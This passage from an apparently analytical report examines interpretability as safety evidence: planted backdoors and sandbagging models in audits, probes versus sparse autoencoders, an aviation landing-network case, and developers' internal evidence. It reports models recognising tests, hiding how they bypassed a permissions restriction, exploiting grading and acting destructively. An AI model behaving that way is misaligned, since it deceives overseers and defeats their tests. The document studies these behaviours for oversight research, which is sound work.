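The main doubt about all these experiments is that a deliberately planted flaw may be easier to find than one that developed over months of training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) give good grounds for this doubt in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They compared the activations of 33 test models with those of the original models, using text unrelated to the planted training. The differences still revealed what that training was about, and an agent that could see them identified its purpose far better than one that could only chat with the models. Ordinary chat training left much fainter traces. Minder and colleagues conclude that the signals in these test models are artificially strong, and recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training.

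The bias can also go the other way. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbagging models may be harder to catch than models that learn to sandbag by accident, because a team designed them to fool the auditors. Training the behaviour in directly also removes one source of evidence, since the model never has to write out reasoning about its strategy.

The company could reduce the problem by testing the search team on copies of its own assistant. It could train a different secret phrase into each of 34 copies, mixing the examples that teach the phrase into a large amount of ordinary training data, and give the team these copies along with untouched ones. Finding all 34 phrases would support a sensitivity of about 91% for phrases planted this way. The company would still need an argument for applying that figure to a phrase that got into the model some other way, and no published experiment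 provides one.

### Probes and SAEs as detectors

A search needs a detector, and the obvious alternative to an SAE feature is a linear probe. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison of the two that contributed to their team's decision to give SAE research a lower priority. The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, with a training set of 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text designed to stop the model from refusing. Some of the harmless ones contained an alarming request inside an innocent task, such as counting the words in the request. The important test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that the detectors had not seen in training.

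The linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. A single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit even the training set. A classifier that read about 20 features fitted the training set and did well on similar prompts, but it was noticeably worse on the new ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the reverse, because they thought a classifier limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

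The SAE did not capture some of the information. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions had an AUROC about 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations on familiar prompts, and 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new ones. Smith and colleagues could not determine whether the rest of the gap arose because the SAE did not learn the right concepts or because "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of concepts that the model uses.

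The SAE also helped improve the probe's training data. While inspecting the features that best separated the two groups of prompts, the researchers noticed one for question marks and realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected the data before training the probe, which might otherwise have learned to detect question marks.

A month earlier, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had reached a similar conclusion on 113 classification tasks. For each task, they chose whichever of several kinds of probe did best on validation data, then checked whether adding SAE-based probes to the options improved the final results. The results got slightly worse with plentiful data and did not improve with scarce data or with classes of very unequal size. Compared directly with ordinary probes, SAE probes did no better when some labels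 were wrong and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues could even find faults in datasets, the job for which SAEs had seemed most useful, by looking at the text to which an ordinary probe responded most strongly.

The clearest result in favour of SAEs comes from a commercial system. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a detector for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agent. Goodfire trained every detector on artificial messages for privacy reasons, then tested it on real ones. The SAE probes found more of the personal data in the real messages than any other kind of probe, and Rakuten put them into use. A small language model trained for the task matched them by one measure and beat them by another.

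Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differs from the earlier ones. The change from artificial to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in other studies, the SAE had fewer features relative to the size of the activations, the task was to label individual tokens, and much of the text was in Japanese. On English text alone, the SAE probes had no advantage. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it also has a working deployment, which most SAE research lacks. A reasonable reading of the three studies is that ordinary probes are the better default for a concept with good labelled examples, and that a company should test both kinds of probe when its examples are artificial.

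These comparisons all named the concept beforehand, so they don't measure everything that a claim of absence depends on. Suppose the auditors' list of concepts includes the actual flaw 40% of the time, and a probe catches 95% of the flaws on the list. The search then catches 38% of hidden flaws overall, however high the AUROC. An SAE needs no list, and in the AI regulation case it pointed the agent to the right subject. The company could use SAEs to find candidate concepts and then train probes for the ones that matter. But the company doesn't know the secret phrase, so it can't build examples to train a probe on, and it can't be sure that the SAE's dictionary contains the phrase.

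### Amodei and Nanda on reliable detection

Amodei's essay argues that searches of a model's internals can become reliable. It describes the goal as an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of revealing many kinds of problem, including deception, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Amodei would bet strongly on reaching this within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

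Amodei starts from the premise that a deceptive model's behaviour is poor evidence about whether it is deceptive. He considers evidence from the internals more independent, as long as developers treat it like a held-out test set. They must not train the model on its internal features, and they should not consult the results too often when deciding how to change the training, because each use leaks a little information about the test. In a few years, interpretability researchers had gone from identifying scattered neurons to identifying millions of features and the first circuits. Amodei expects this progress to continue, but worries that AI systems with the abilities of a "country of geniuses" could arrive before interpretability has advanced far enough, as early as 2026 or 2027.

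Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team behind the harmful-intent study, replied soon afterwards. Nanda once saw interpretability as the route to highly reliable safeguards and accepts that tests of behaviour have deep problems, but objects that interpretability has problems just as deep. SAEs leave things out, researchers have no ground truth for checking explanations, and a model may contain a long tail of messy special-case rules alongside its cleaner mechanisms. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that current tools can't read it. To rule out deception, researchers would have to know how much of the model they need to understand, and Nanda asks whether that is 90%, 99% or 99.99%. Interpretability may therefore show that a model is misaligned, but failure to do so "tells us little".

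The arithmetic supports Nanda's view for any method with low sensitivity. At 30% sensitivity, a positive result raises the probability of a flaw from 10% to 40%, while a negative result lowers it only to 7.6%. At 95% sensitivity, a negative result would lower it to 0.6%, the kind of result Amodei hopes for. Nanda and Amodei therefore disagree mainly about how high sensitivity can get, and how soon. Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. If detection had to achieve that alone, showing it at 95% confidence would require testing the method on nearly 3,000 planted flaws without missing any.

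To get around this problem, one reader suggested to Nanda that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. Another commenter agreed in principle but knew of no explanation that accounts for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it covers. A separate reply objected that an SAE's reconstruction can contain information that nobody has interpreted, so researchers may understand less than the reconstruction suggests. The replacement models described earlier also fall far short of 99.9%.

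Nanda's alternative is to combine several imperfect safeguards that fail in different ways. AuditBench provides some support for this. The agent with Petri's reports identified excessive deference in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the agent with chat alone, but it identified the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37, compared with 60. If a company ran both audits separately and their failures were independent, at least one would identify the deference about 74% of the time and the animal-welfare behaviour about 97% of the time. However, the second audit would not help if both missed the same well-hidden flaw, and the false alarms of the two audits would add up.

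Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that even when a search of the internals raises an alarm, the result is unlikely to persuade outsiders if it is the main evidence of a problem. It could support one interpretation of the model's visible behavior, and it would be more useful if it led researchers to an input on which the model behaves badly. An alarm for the secret phrase would be far more convincing if the company could then recover the phrase and show what it unlocks.

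Better audit results would give either Amodei or Nanda a reason to reconsider. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (December 2025) argued that researchers should judge their methods by measurable tasks on current models that are connected to a specific safety goal, a standard that such audits could meet. Amodei's forecast would gain strong support if, in a blind audit that included sound models, tools that read the internals found flaws in a new model that prompting had missed, without having been tuned on similar flaws. Flaws that developers discovered only after release would make an especially good test, because nobody planted them and a developer could give the older version of the model to auditors who had not heard about the flaw. If these tools still fail to beat prompting as the models and the auditing agents improve, that would be evidence against the forecast. On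 AuditBench, which Anthropic's own researchers helped to build, prompting was still ahead in February 2026.

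## A worked case from aviation: a vision system for landing

Explanations of a network that finds the corners of a runway in an image are easier to check than explanations of a language model. Nobody can list the concepts that a language model ought to represent, but the runway network has a narrow task, researchers know the right answers, and the network should clearly depend on the runway and not on the colour of the grass. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) built such a network and examined its activations for evidence that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) might accept.

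### What EASA asks for

Software on commercial aircraft has to follow the DO-178C standard. As Valentin and colleagues point out, DO-178C treats testing as only one part of verification, because tests alone can't show that there are no errors. Engineers do the rest by specifying each part of the software and then reviewing and analysing it. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, says that DO-178 and similar standards are insufficient for AI because its development is driven by data rather than requirements.

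EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) defines as the planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained component should then meet its requirements, handle new data and be robust.

The work follows a W-shaped process, which EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean devised in a joint project that ended in 2020. Traditional development follows a V, down from requirements to detailed design and back up through verification. A network needs a second V because developers first train it and then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, and they have to verify the result each time. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the steps, which come to roughly this:

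1. Write the requirements for the component.
2. Collect, label and process the data.
3. Choose performance measures and candidate architectures, then train the network.
4. Evaluate the trained network on separate test data, to learn how well it generalises and where it fails.
5. Convert the network for the aircraft's hardware and verify that it still performs as required.
6. Check independently that the data was representative and that developers used it correctly, then verify the whole component against its requirements.

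A developer could finish all six steps without examining the network's activations. EASA concedes that the process may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough, so it adds objectives for explainability. Pilots need explanations they can use in flight, while engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need more detail. For these specialists, an explanation should at least strengthen the link between input and output, help to detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the network has no unintended behaviours. The developer chooses the methods, and EASA's examples for image networks include visualising filters and finding the inputs that activate them most strongly.

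EASA also asks that the system monitor during use whether its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for, whether its outputs stay within their performance limits, and whether its confidence in those outputs is high enough.

Valentin and colleagues argue that EASA also wants developers to monitor a system's "situation representation", which they take to mean the features a network computes between its input and its output. EASA uses the term more loosely, for the machine equivalent of a person's situation awareness, and asks that a system be able to build a representation of its environment, its own state and the state of its user. The objective belongs to a chapter on human-AI teaming and applies to systems that collaborate with people, such as a virtual co-pilot. It doesn't mention activations, and an ordinary database of positions and system states might satisfy it. Evidence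 from inside a network could help a developer meet EASA's explainability objectives, but EASA doesn't require it.

### The state of the rules

The concept paper is not binding. As part of its formal rulemaking, EASA published its first proposed regulations on AI on 10 November 2025. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply these standards to particular areas of aviation. EASA planned to issue it in 2026, according to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025).

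Valentin and colleagues worked from Issue 02 of the concept paper. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) described explainability as the information people need to understand a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs, in as much detail as the context requires.

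EASA wrote the November proposal in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency to users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A developer could include findings about activations in the documentation, but the Act does not require them. The main safety standards for road vehicles, ISO 26262 (malfunctions) and ISO 21448 (hazards that arise without a malfunction), do not require them either.

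### From an image to four corners

The network marks the four corners of the runway in an image taken during the approach. Other software compares these positions with the known shape of the runway to work out where the camera is. The runway may be less than ten pixels wide at first, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the flight path.

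Valentin and colleagues started from DINOv2-S, a vision transformer already trained on general images, and trained it further on LARDv2, a dataset of runway approaches. The images in LARDv2 come from the flight simulator X-Plane, Google Earth Studio, and satellite images from ArcGIS and Bing Maps, rather than from cameras on aircraft.

The network divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 square patches and computes an embedding $z_p$ of 384 numbers for each patch $p$. For each corner $k$, the output layer has a list of weights $w_k$, which turns every patch's embedding into a score. A softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the predicted corner is the average of the patch centres $c_p$, weighted by those shares:

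$$\alpha_{pk} = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot z_p}}{\sum_q e^{w_k \cdot z_q}}, \qquad \text{corner}_k = \sum_p \alpha_{pk}\, c_p.$$

Valentin and colleagues kept the output layer small, at about 1,500 parameters, so that earlier layers must do nearly all the processing needed to find the runway and the embeddings must contain the results. As in Ward and Habli's retinal system, the last stage receives only the intermediate result that a reviewer can examine.

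The median error on the test images was 1.9 pixels. Valentin and colleagues consider this typically acceptable, though about half the images had errors close to or above two pixels. The mean was 4.4 pixels because some difficult images had much larger errors. In many of these, the runway was hidden or partly out of frame.

### Splitting the embeddings into atoms

Valentin and colleagues split the embeddings with K-SVD, the classical method that searches for a sparse code instead of computing one with an encoder. Their dictionary has 512 features, which they call atoms, and at most eight can be active in any one embedding.

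Valentin and colleagues fitted the dictionary to five embeddings per image: the four patches that the output layer weighted most, and one embedding that summarises the whole image. They selected patches because those showing only background outnumber those relevant to the task by almost 100 to 1, and would have dominated the dictionary. The 47,472 test images gave about 237,000 embeddings. The dictionary's atoms explained more than 90% of the variance in a held-out batch of these embeddings.

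They take this as confirmation that the atoms approximate the embeddings faithfully, but variance explained is weak evidence about the network's behaviour. Feeding the rebuilt embeddings to the output layer and measuring how far the corners move would test predictive faithfulness directly. They report no such test, which matters because a shift of two pixels is already serious.

### Sorting content from style

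A network can reduce its training error by using image properties unrelated to runways, such as the colour palette of one simulator. Valentin and colleagues want to separate atoms for such "style" from atoms for "content", meaning the structure of the runway and its surroundings. They treat the four image sources as showing the same task in different styles, so they expect a content atom to be active about equally often in all four.

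They measure how often each atom $j$ is active on the patches from source $s$, written $p_j^s$, and compute the coefficient of variation:

$$\text{CV}_j = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } p_j^s \text{ over the four sources}}{\text{mean of } p_j^s \text{ over the four sources}}.$$

An atom active on 4%, 5%, 5% and 6% of patches in the four sources has a coefficient of about 0.14. An atom active on 17% of patches in one source and 1% in each of the others has the same mean but a coefficient of about 1.4. Atoms below the median coefficient count as content and the rest as style.

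They then looked at the patches that most strongly activated some of the atoms. Content atoms responded to threshold markings, the edges of the tarmac and horizon lines, while style atoms responded to rendering artefacts and textures. This is encouraging, but they show only a slightly curated set of eight atoms, with four patches for each. Looking only at the strongest activations can also hide both false alarms and misses. A reviewer could be much more thorough, since checking all 512 atoms in the dictionary would take about 17 hours at two minutes each.

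Equal activity across the four sources does not prove that an atom is relevant to landing. Valentin and colleagues give the example of an atom for clear skies, which counts as content if every source has clear skies. Conversely, if one source happened to include more close-up views, an atom for threshold markings would be active more often there and might be misclassified as style.

Another problem with the median is that it puts half the atoms in each group whatever the network has learned. Even a network that had learned nothing about runways would have 256 "content" atoms. The two groups are therefore no evidence that the network separates content from style. That evidence has to come from inspecting the atoms and testing how the network uses them.

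### Whether the output relies on content

To measure how much the output relies on each atom, Valentin and colleagues multiply two quantities. One is how closely the atom's direction $d_j$ lines up with the output weights, and the other is the atom's average strength over all patches, counting zero when it is inactive:

$$\text{score}_j = \lVert W d_j \rVert \times \mathbb{E}\,|x_j|,$$

where $W$ contains the weights for all four corners and $x_j$ is the atom's strength. They add up the scores of the content atoms and divide by the total. They also did this for a network with the same architecture that they had trained from random starting weights. Each result is an average over five training runs.

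| | Pretrained network | Network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, training images | 1.6 pixels | 1.7 pixels |
| Mean error, test images | 4.4 pixels | 7.4 pixels |
| Share of reliance on content | 82% | 80% |

Both networks fit the training images about equally well, but the one trained from scratch does much worse on new images. One possible cause is reliance on style, which the score is meant to detect. But the two networks' shares are statistically indistinguishable, and Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't explain the difference in test performance.

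A share of about 80% may not even show a preference for content. Suppose every atom lines up equally well with the output weights and is equally strong when active. Content atoms are active on 2% of patches in all four sources, while style atoms are active on 2% of patches in one source and nowhere else. If the sources are the same size, style atoms are active on 0.5% of patches overall, and the content share is

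$$\frac{2}{2 + 0.5} = 80\%.$$

The output layer in this example does not favour any type of atom, so content atoms score higher only because the sorting rule selects atoms that are active everywhere. Real atoms are less tidy, so this doesn't prove that the measured result is an artefact. Recomputing the share with random output weights would help settle the question, but the paper does not report this control.

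The reliance score can also mislead because it averages over all 256 patches, whereas the softmax depends only on differences between patch scores. An atom that adds 5 to every patch's score has no effect on the predicted corner. An atom that adds 5 to only one patch's score multiplies that patch's weight relative to the others by $e^5 \approx 148$, which could determine the predicted corner. If both atoms align equally well with the output weights, the first gets a reliance score 256 times as high as the second.

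Ablation would avoid both problems, and it would take unusually little computation here. To remove an atom, a researcher subtracts its contribution from each patch's score, recomputes the softmax and measures how far the corners move, without running the rest of the network again. Valentin and colleagues leave ablation to future work, so nobody has tested the atoms' causal relevance.

Even a successful ablation would cover only the last step. A vision transformer mixes information between patches, so an atom active on a runway threshold may partly depend on something elsewhere in the image. The network could therefore be using a shortcut to compute a feature that looks like content.

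The stability of the atoms is also untested. The total share of reliance is fairly consistent across the five training runs, but showing that the same atoms reappear would require matching them between runs. Valentin and colleagues list this among the steps towards evidence fit for certification, along with an analysis of the dictionary's coverage and a formal specification of which atoms should count as content. Such a specification would improve on the median, because a network could fail to meet it.

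### A monitor for missing features

The softmax shares always add up to 1, so the network marks four corners even in a picture of an empty field. Valentin and colleagues therefore built a monitor to reject images in which the network has not detected enough of the features it needs. They call such images "out of model scope". An image can be out of model scope even if it falls within the system's design conditions and produces a confident output.

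The monitor averages the patch embeddings, using the same weights that the output layer uses to place the corners, and finds the atoms that make up the result. It records only whether each atom is active ($a_j = 1$) or not ($a_j = 0$), and computes the probability that the image is usable:

$$P(\text{usable}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j\Big), \qquad b \le 0,\quad \beta_j \ge 0,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Because $b$ can't be positive and the weights $\beta_j$ can't be negative, the monitor leans towards rejection unless it finds atoms it recognises. With invented values of $b = -3$ and $\beta_j = 2$ for each recognised atom, the probability is 5% with none of them active, 27% with one and 95% with three. A penalty on the size of the weights sets most of them to zero, which leaves a short list that a reviewer can read.

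Valentin and colleagues used crops that contained the runway as usable examples and crops of the same images that left out all four runway corners as unusable ones. At one illustrative setting of the penalty, the monitor used 34 of the 512 atoms and reached an AUROC of 0.96 on the held-out crops. Content atoms made up 78% of those selected, compared with the 50% expected from a random choice.

The monitor is the best-supported result in the paper because it does not depend on the untested causal claim. Taking both kinds of crop from the same images was also a good precaution because it stopped the monitor from separating them by rendering style alone.

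The test is still much easier than what the monitor would have to do in operation. It has some practical relevance, because a crop with no runway corners could reach the network if the earlier stage that locates the runway failed. The harder cases are images in which the runway is visible but the network misreads it, perhaps because of snow or glare. The test set contained a long tail of images with large errors, but the paper doesn't report whether the monitor gave those images lower scores. It also gives no results for established alternatives on the same crops, such as checking whether several networks disagree. Valentin and colleagues see their monitor as a complement to these methods, with the advantage that it shows which atoms were missing.

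Two details might make the result look better than it is. Valentin and colleagues fitted the dictionary to the test images before splitting them into sets for training and evaluating the monitor, so the dictionary had already been fitted to the evaluation images. Also, about seven of the 34 selected atoms were style atoms. Since no weight can be negative, these atoms can only make the monitor more likely to accept an image, and it may sometimes accept one partly because it looks like one of the four sources.

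### Conditions that a safe network must meet

Valentin and colleagues accept that a full account of a deep network is out of reach, and propose conditions that are necessary for assurance. The network must separate content from style, and its output must rely mostly on content. They also argue that during a flight, the output is trustworthy only when the content atoms it relies on are present. Failing any of these checks is a reason for distrust, but a network that passes can still go wrong in other ways, and Valentin and colleagues don't claim that it is safe.

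For example, the monitor might not detect that the network has chosen the wrong parallel runway. About 64% of the dataset comes from airports with parallel runways, and the researchers indicate which one to use by painting a small coloured square in the top-left patch. They exclude that patch when they fit the dictionary and analyse the atoms. If the network ignored the square and marked the corners of the wrong runway, it would presumably still activate atoms for threshold markings and tarmac edges, as it would for the correct one.

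Passing a necessary condition for safety is good evidence of safety only if unsafe networks tend to fail it. No network can fail the median split, and the reliance score was about the same for a network with much larger errors. Researchers could test whether the score ever detects a problem by training a network on images in which a rendering artefact reveals the runway's position. If the share of reliance on content didn't drop for that network, a high share would be very weak evidence of safety.

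### One catastrophic failure per billion hours

The safety target for large passenger aircraft is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Valentin and colleagues note that actual fatal accident rates are within a factor of 10 to 100 of this target. They present their work as a building block for a safety case and do not estimate a failure rate.

An AUROC of 0.96 is hard to relate to that target because it doesn't determine how many unusable images get through. If the monitor's scores for usable and unusable images followed normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that rejected 1% of usable images would catch only about 56% of unusable ones. A landing system sees many images on each approach, so it could probably work with a higher rejection rate. But consecutive images tend to share the same fog or glare, so the monitor may miss a whole run of unusable ones.

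Suppose a flight hour includes one landing, the network gives a dangerously wrong position on one landing in 10,000, and an undetected error is catastrophic. If no other safeguard caught these errors, the monitor could miss at most one in 100,000 of them and still meet the target. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would require the monitor to catch every error in a test of about 300,000 independent errors. That is more than six times the number of images in the LARDv2 test set, most of which do not lead to dangerous errors.

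A real aircraft would not depend on one monitor. Pilots and other instruments can catch a wrong position, and earlier work on landing systems checks whether the predicted corners are geometrically consistent.

This experiment could not satisfy EASA's limits on machine learning. EASA ranks components by how much safety depends on them, with level A the most critical. Under Issue 02, it will not initially accept machine learning at levels A or B, and it will initially accept unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, only at level D. K-SVD is unsupervised, so a developer who wanted to fly this monitor would first have to ask EASA whether the level D limit applies to the monitor's dictionary.

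## How AI developers use internal evidence in safety assessments

Developers of language models release new ones every few months and largely decide for themselves how much safety evidence is enough, whereas an aircraft maker needs a regulator's approval before a vision system can fly. Anthropic has used evidence from inside its models in many of its assessments and publishes it in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany a release. Much of this evidence concerns evaluation awareness, which is when a model internally represents its situation as a test. Such a model may behave better in tests than in real use, so developers need to know how far to trust the results.

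### Suppressing the signs of a test

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than earlier models on many safety tests, but it often wrote in its reasoning that the scenario looked like a test. Anthropic examined how the model's features had changed during training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger and were active on a series of emails designed to trick the model into blackmail. When the researchers steered the activations away from these features, the model mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

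The experiment weakens the safety claim that the better scores reflected how the model would behave in real use, because some of the good behaviour depended on features associated with recognising tests. But a feature labelled as representing suspicious content could also help a model recognise a real scam, so suppressing it might cause misbehaviour by making the model easier to deceive. *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, a commentary on the system card, argues that test awareness was not the main reason for the improvement, since scores also rose on tests that gave the model too little context to tell them from real use.

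Anthropic didn't have to settle this before releasing Sonnet 4.5. Its policy at the time based safeguards on a model's dangerous capabilities, and the same commentary places Sonnet 4.5 well below the thresholds for ASL-4, the level for which Grosse wrote the three sketches. The evidence helped readers decide how much to discount the scores.

Anthropic has since regularly suppressed these features in its testing, including for Claude Opus 4.5 and, in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

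### Features for concealment

Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless actions and then covered them up. In one case it hid how it had worked around a permissions restriction, and in another that it had seen the correct answer. Its written reasoning did not always make clear whether the concealment was deliberate.

Anthropic investigated the model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through it. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the system card, the researchers identified important features by using gradients to estimate how much a small change in each feature would change the output. They found that features for avoiding suspicion were active even when the model's written reasoning was ambiguous. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same site, concludes that the model was internally aware that its actions were deceptive.

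Activity in a feature labelled "avoiding suspicion" is not enough to show that a model left out information intentionally, because the feature might be active on any text about concealment, including a security report about concealment by someone else. To support a claim about intent, researchers would have to show that the feature stays inactive when the model leaves out the same information by mistake.

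Steering gave more direct evidence about causes. Surprisingly, pushing the activations towards peaceful, relaxed emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Pushing them towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. A developer who tried to make the model safer by making it calmer could therefore have made it more destructive.

In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes acted destructively in pursuit of a user's goals, and interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive. Digital Applied (2026) reports from the model's system card that in coding environments where cheating was a high risk, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of grading, and 6% involved actively exploiting it. The model almost never put this awareness into writing. It affected how the model presented its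 work but not the code itself.

These findings are evidence against the claim that a developer can judge a model's intentions from what it writes. Anthropic still launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same underlying model. In the launch announcement, it based its statement about alignment on an automated assessment of behaviour, in which the level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8.

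### From activations to sentences

An SAE gives researchers a list of active features, which they still have to interpret. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) gives them a description in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It uses two further copies of the model under study, one to turn an activation into text and the other to turn the text back into an activation:

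1. The researchers take an activation $h$ from one layer of the original model and scale it to length 1.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation $R(z)$.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the reconstructor to make its errors smaller.

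The training objective is to minimise the average squared error,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2\right],$$

where $V(h)$ is the distribution of descriptions that the verbalizer writes for $h$.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable, and in some early runs the text degenerated into nonsense while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and then penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far. The reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after the first stage and 60% to 80% by the end of training, leaving 20% to 40% unexplained.

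The two copies could also have developed a private code, hidden in the word order or phrasing. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

### Why an accurate reconstruction can come from a false description

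The training objective scores the description as a whole, and a false sentence can improve the score. Suppose an activation has two parts, 0.8 for Korean history and 0.6 for official records. The reconstructor produces $(0.8, 0)$ from the true sentence "This is about Korean history", with a squared error of 0.36. The verbalizer then adds "It quotes the annals of the Joseon dynasty", and the reconstruction becomes $(0.8, 0.5)$, with an error of 0.01. The input text quotes no such annals, but the added sentence removes 97% of the error because it moves the reconstruction towards official records.

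The numbers are invented, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw this kind of mistake, which they call a confabulation. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. The verbalizer made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training even as the reconstructions improved.

Researchers measured how much each claim contributed to the reconstruction by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. However, the results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were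 more likely to be true.

All these checks concern claims that anyone can compare with the input text, which isn't possible for a claim such as "the model is trying to mislead the grader". The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer a plausible motive that the activation doesn't contain. Its initial training may encourage this, because the researchers asked Opus 4.5 to write the summaries as descriptions of what a language model must be "thinking about". They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

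Editing a description and observing the effect on the original model gives better evidence. When Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". This supports the claim that the model had planned its rhyme, but it doesn't validate the rest of the description, which mentioned lines of verse that were not in the prompt.

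### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it, and often before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. The researchers suspected that the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they later found such examples. This is the most convincing use of the method, because the training data supports the explanation whether or not the descriptions were accurate.

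In another case, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and tracing the influence of SAE features, a separate method, gave the same result. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. That conclusion is less certain than the one about the arithmetic, because it depends on where certain words appeared in descriptions that are often wrong in their details.

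The descriptions also showed evaluation awareness that the model had not put into writing. In a test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, one description read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." To measure how often this happened across many tests, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if the description of any of them referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% for real conversations.

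Counting any one of 50 descriptions makes the measure sensitive to small error rates. If the model that graded the descriptions wrongly flagged 1% of them independently, then

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 40\%$$

of ordinary conversations would count as aware. The actual figure of under 1% shows that false flags are much rarer than that on ordinary text. They could be more common on tests, because a description of an exam question can resemble a claim that the model recognises an exam.

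Two experiments make this explanation less likely. Steering Opus 4.6 towards representing its situation as a test raised measured awareness, and steering it away lowered it. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real requests also tended to lower it, though several differences were within the noise. The measure therefore seems to track awareness, but it can't give the true rate. On the blackmail test, it showed less awareness than the model expressed in writing, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens often didn't include the relevant passage.

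Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* bases its safety argument for Opus 4.6 on experience with earlier models, an alignment assessment that found no dangerous coherent goals, and the model's inability to undermine that assessment. The internal findings about deception and evaluation awareness are relevant to the last two points. Without them, Anthropic would have less reason to trust its behavioural tests, but it would still have those tests, its experience with earlier models and evidence that Opus 4.6 was unreliable on complex tasks.

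### Searching for a hidden motive

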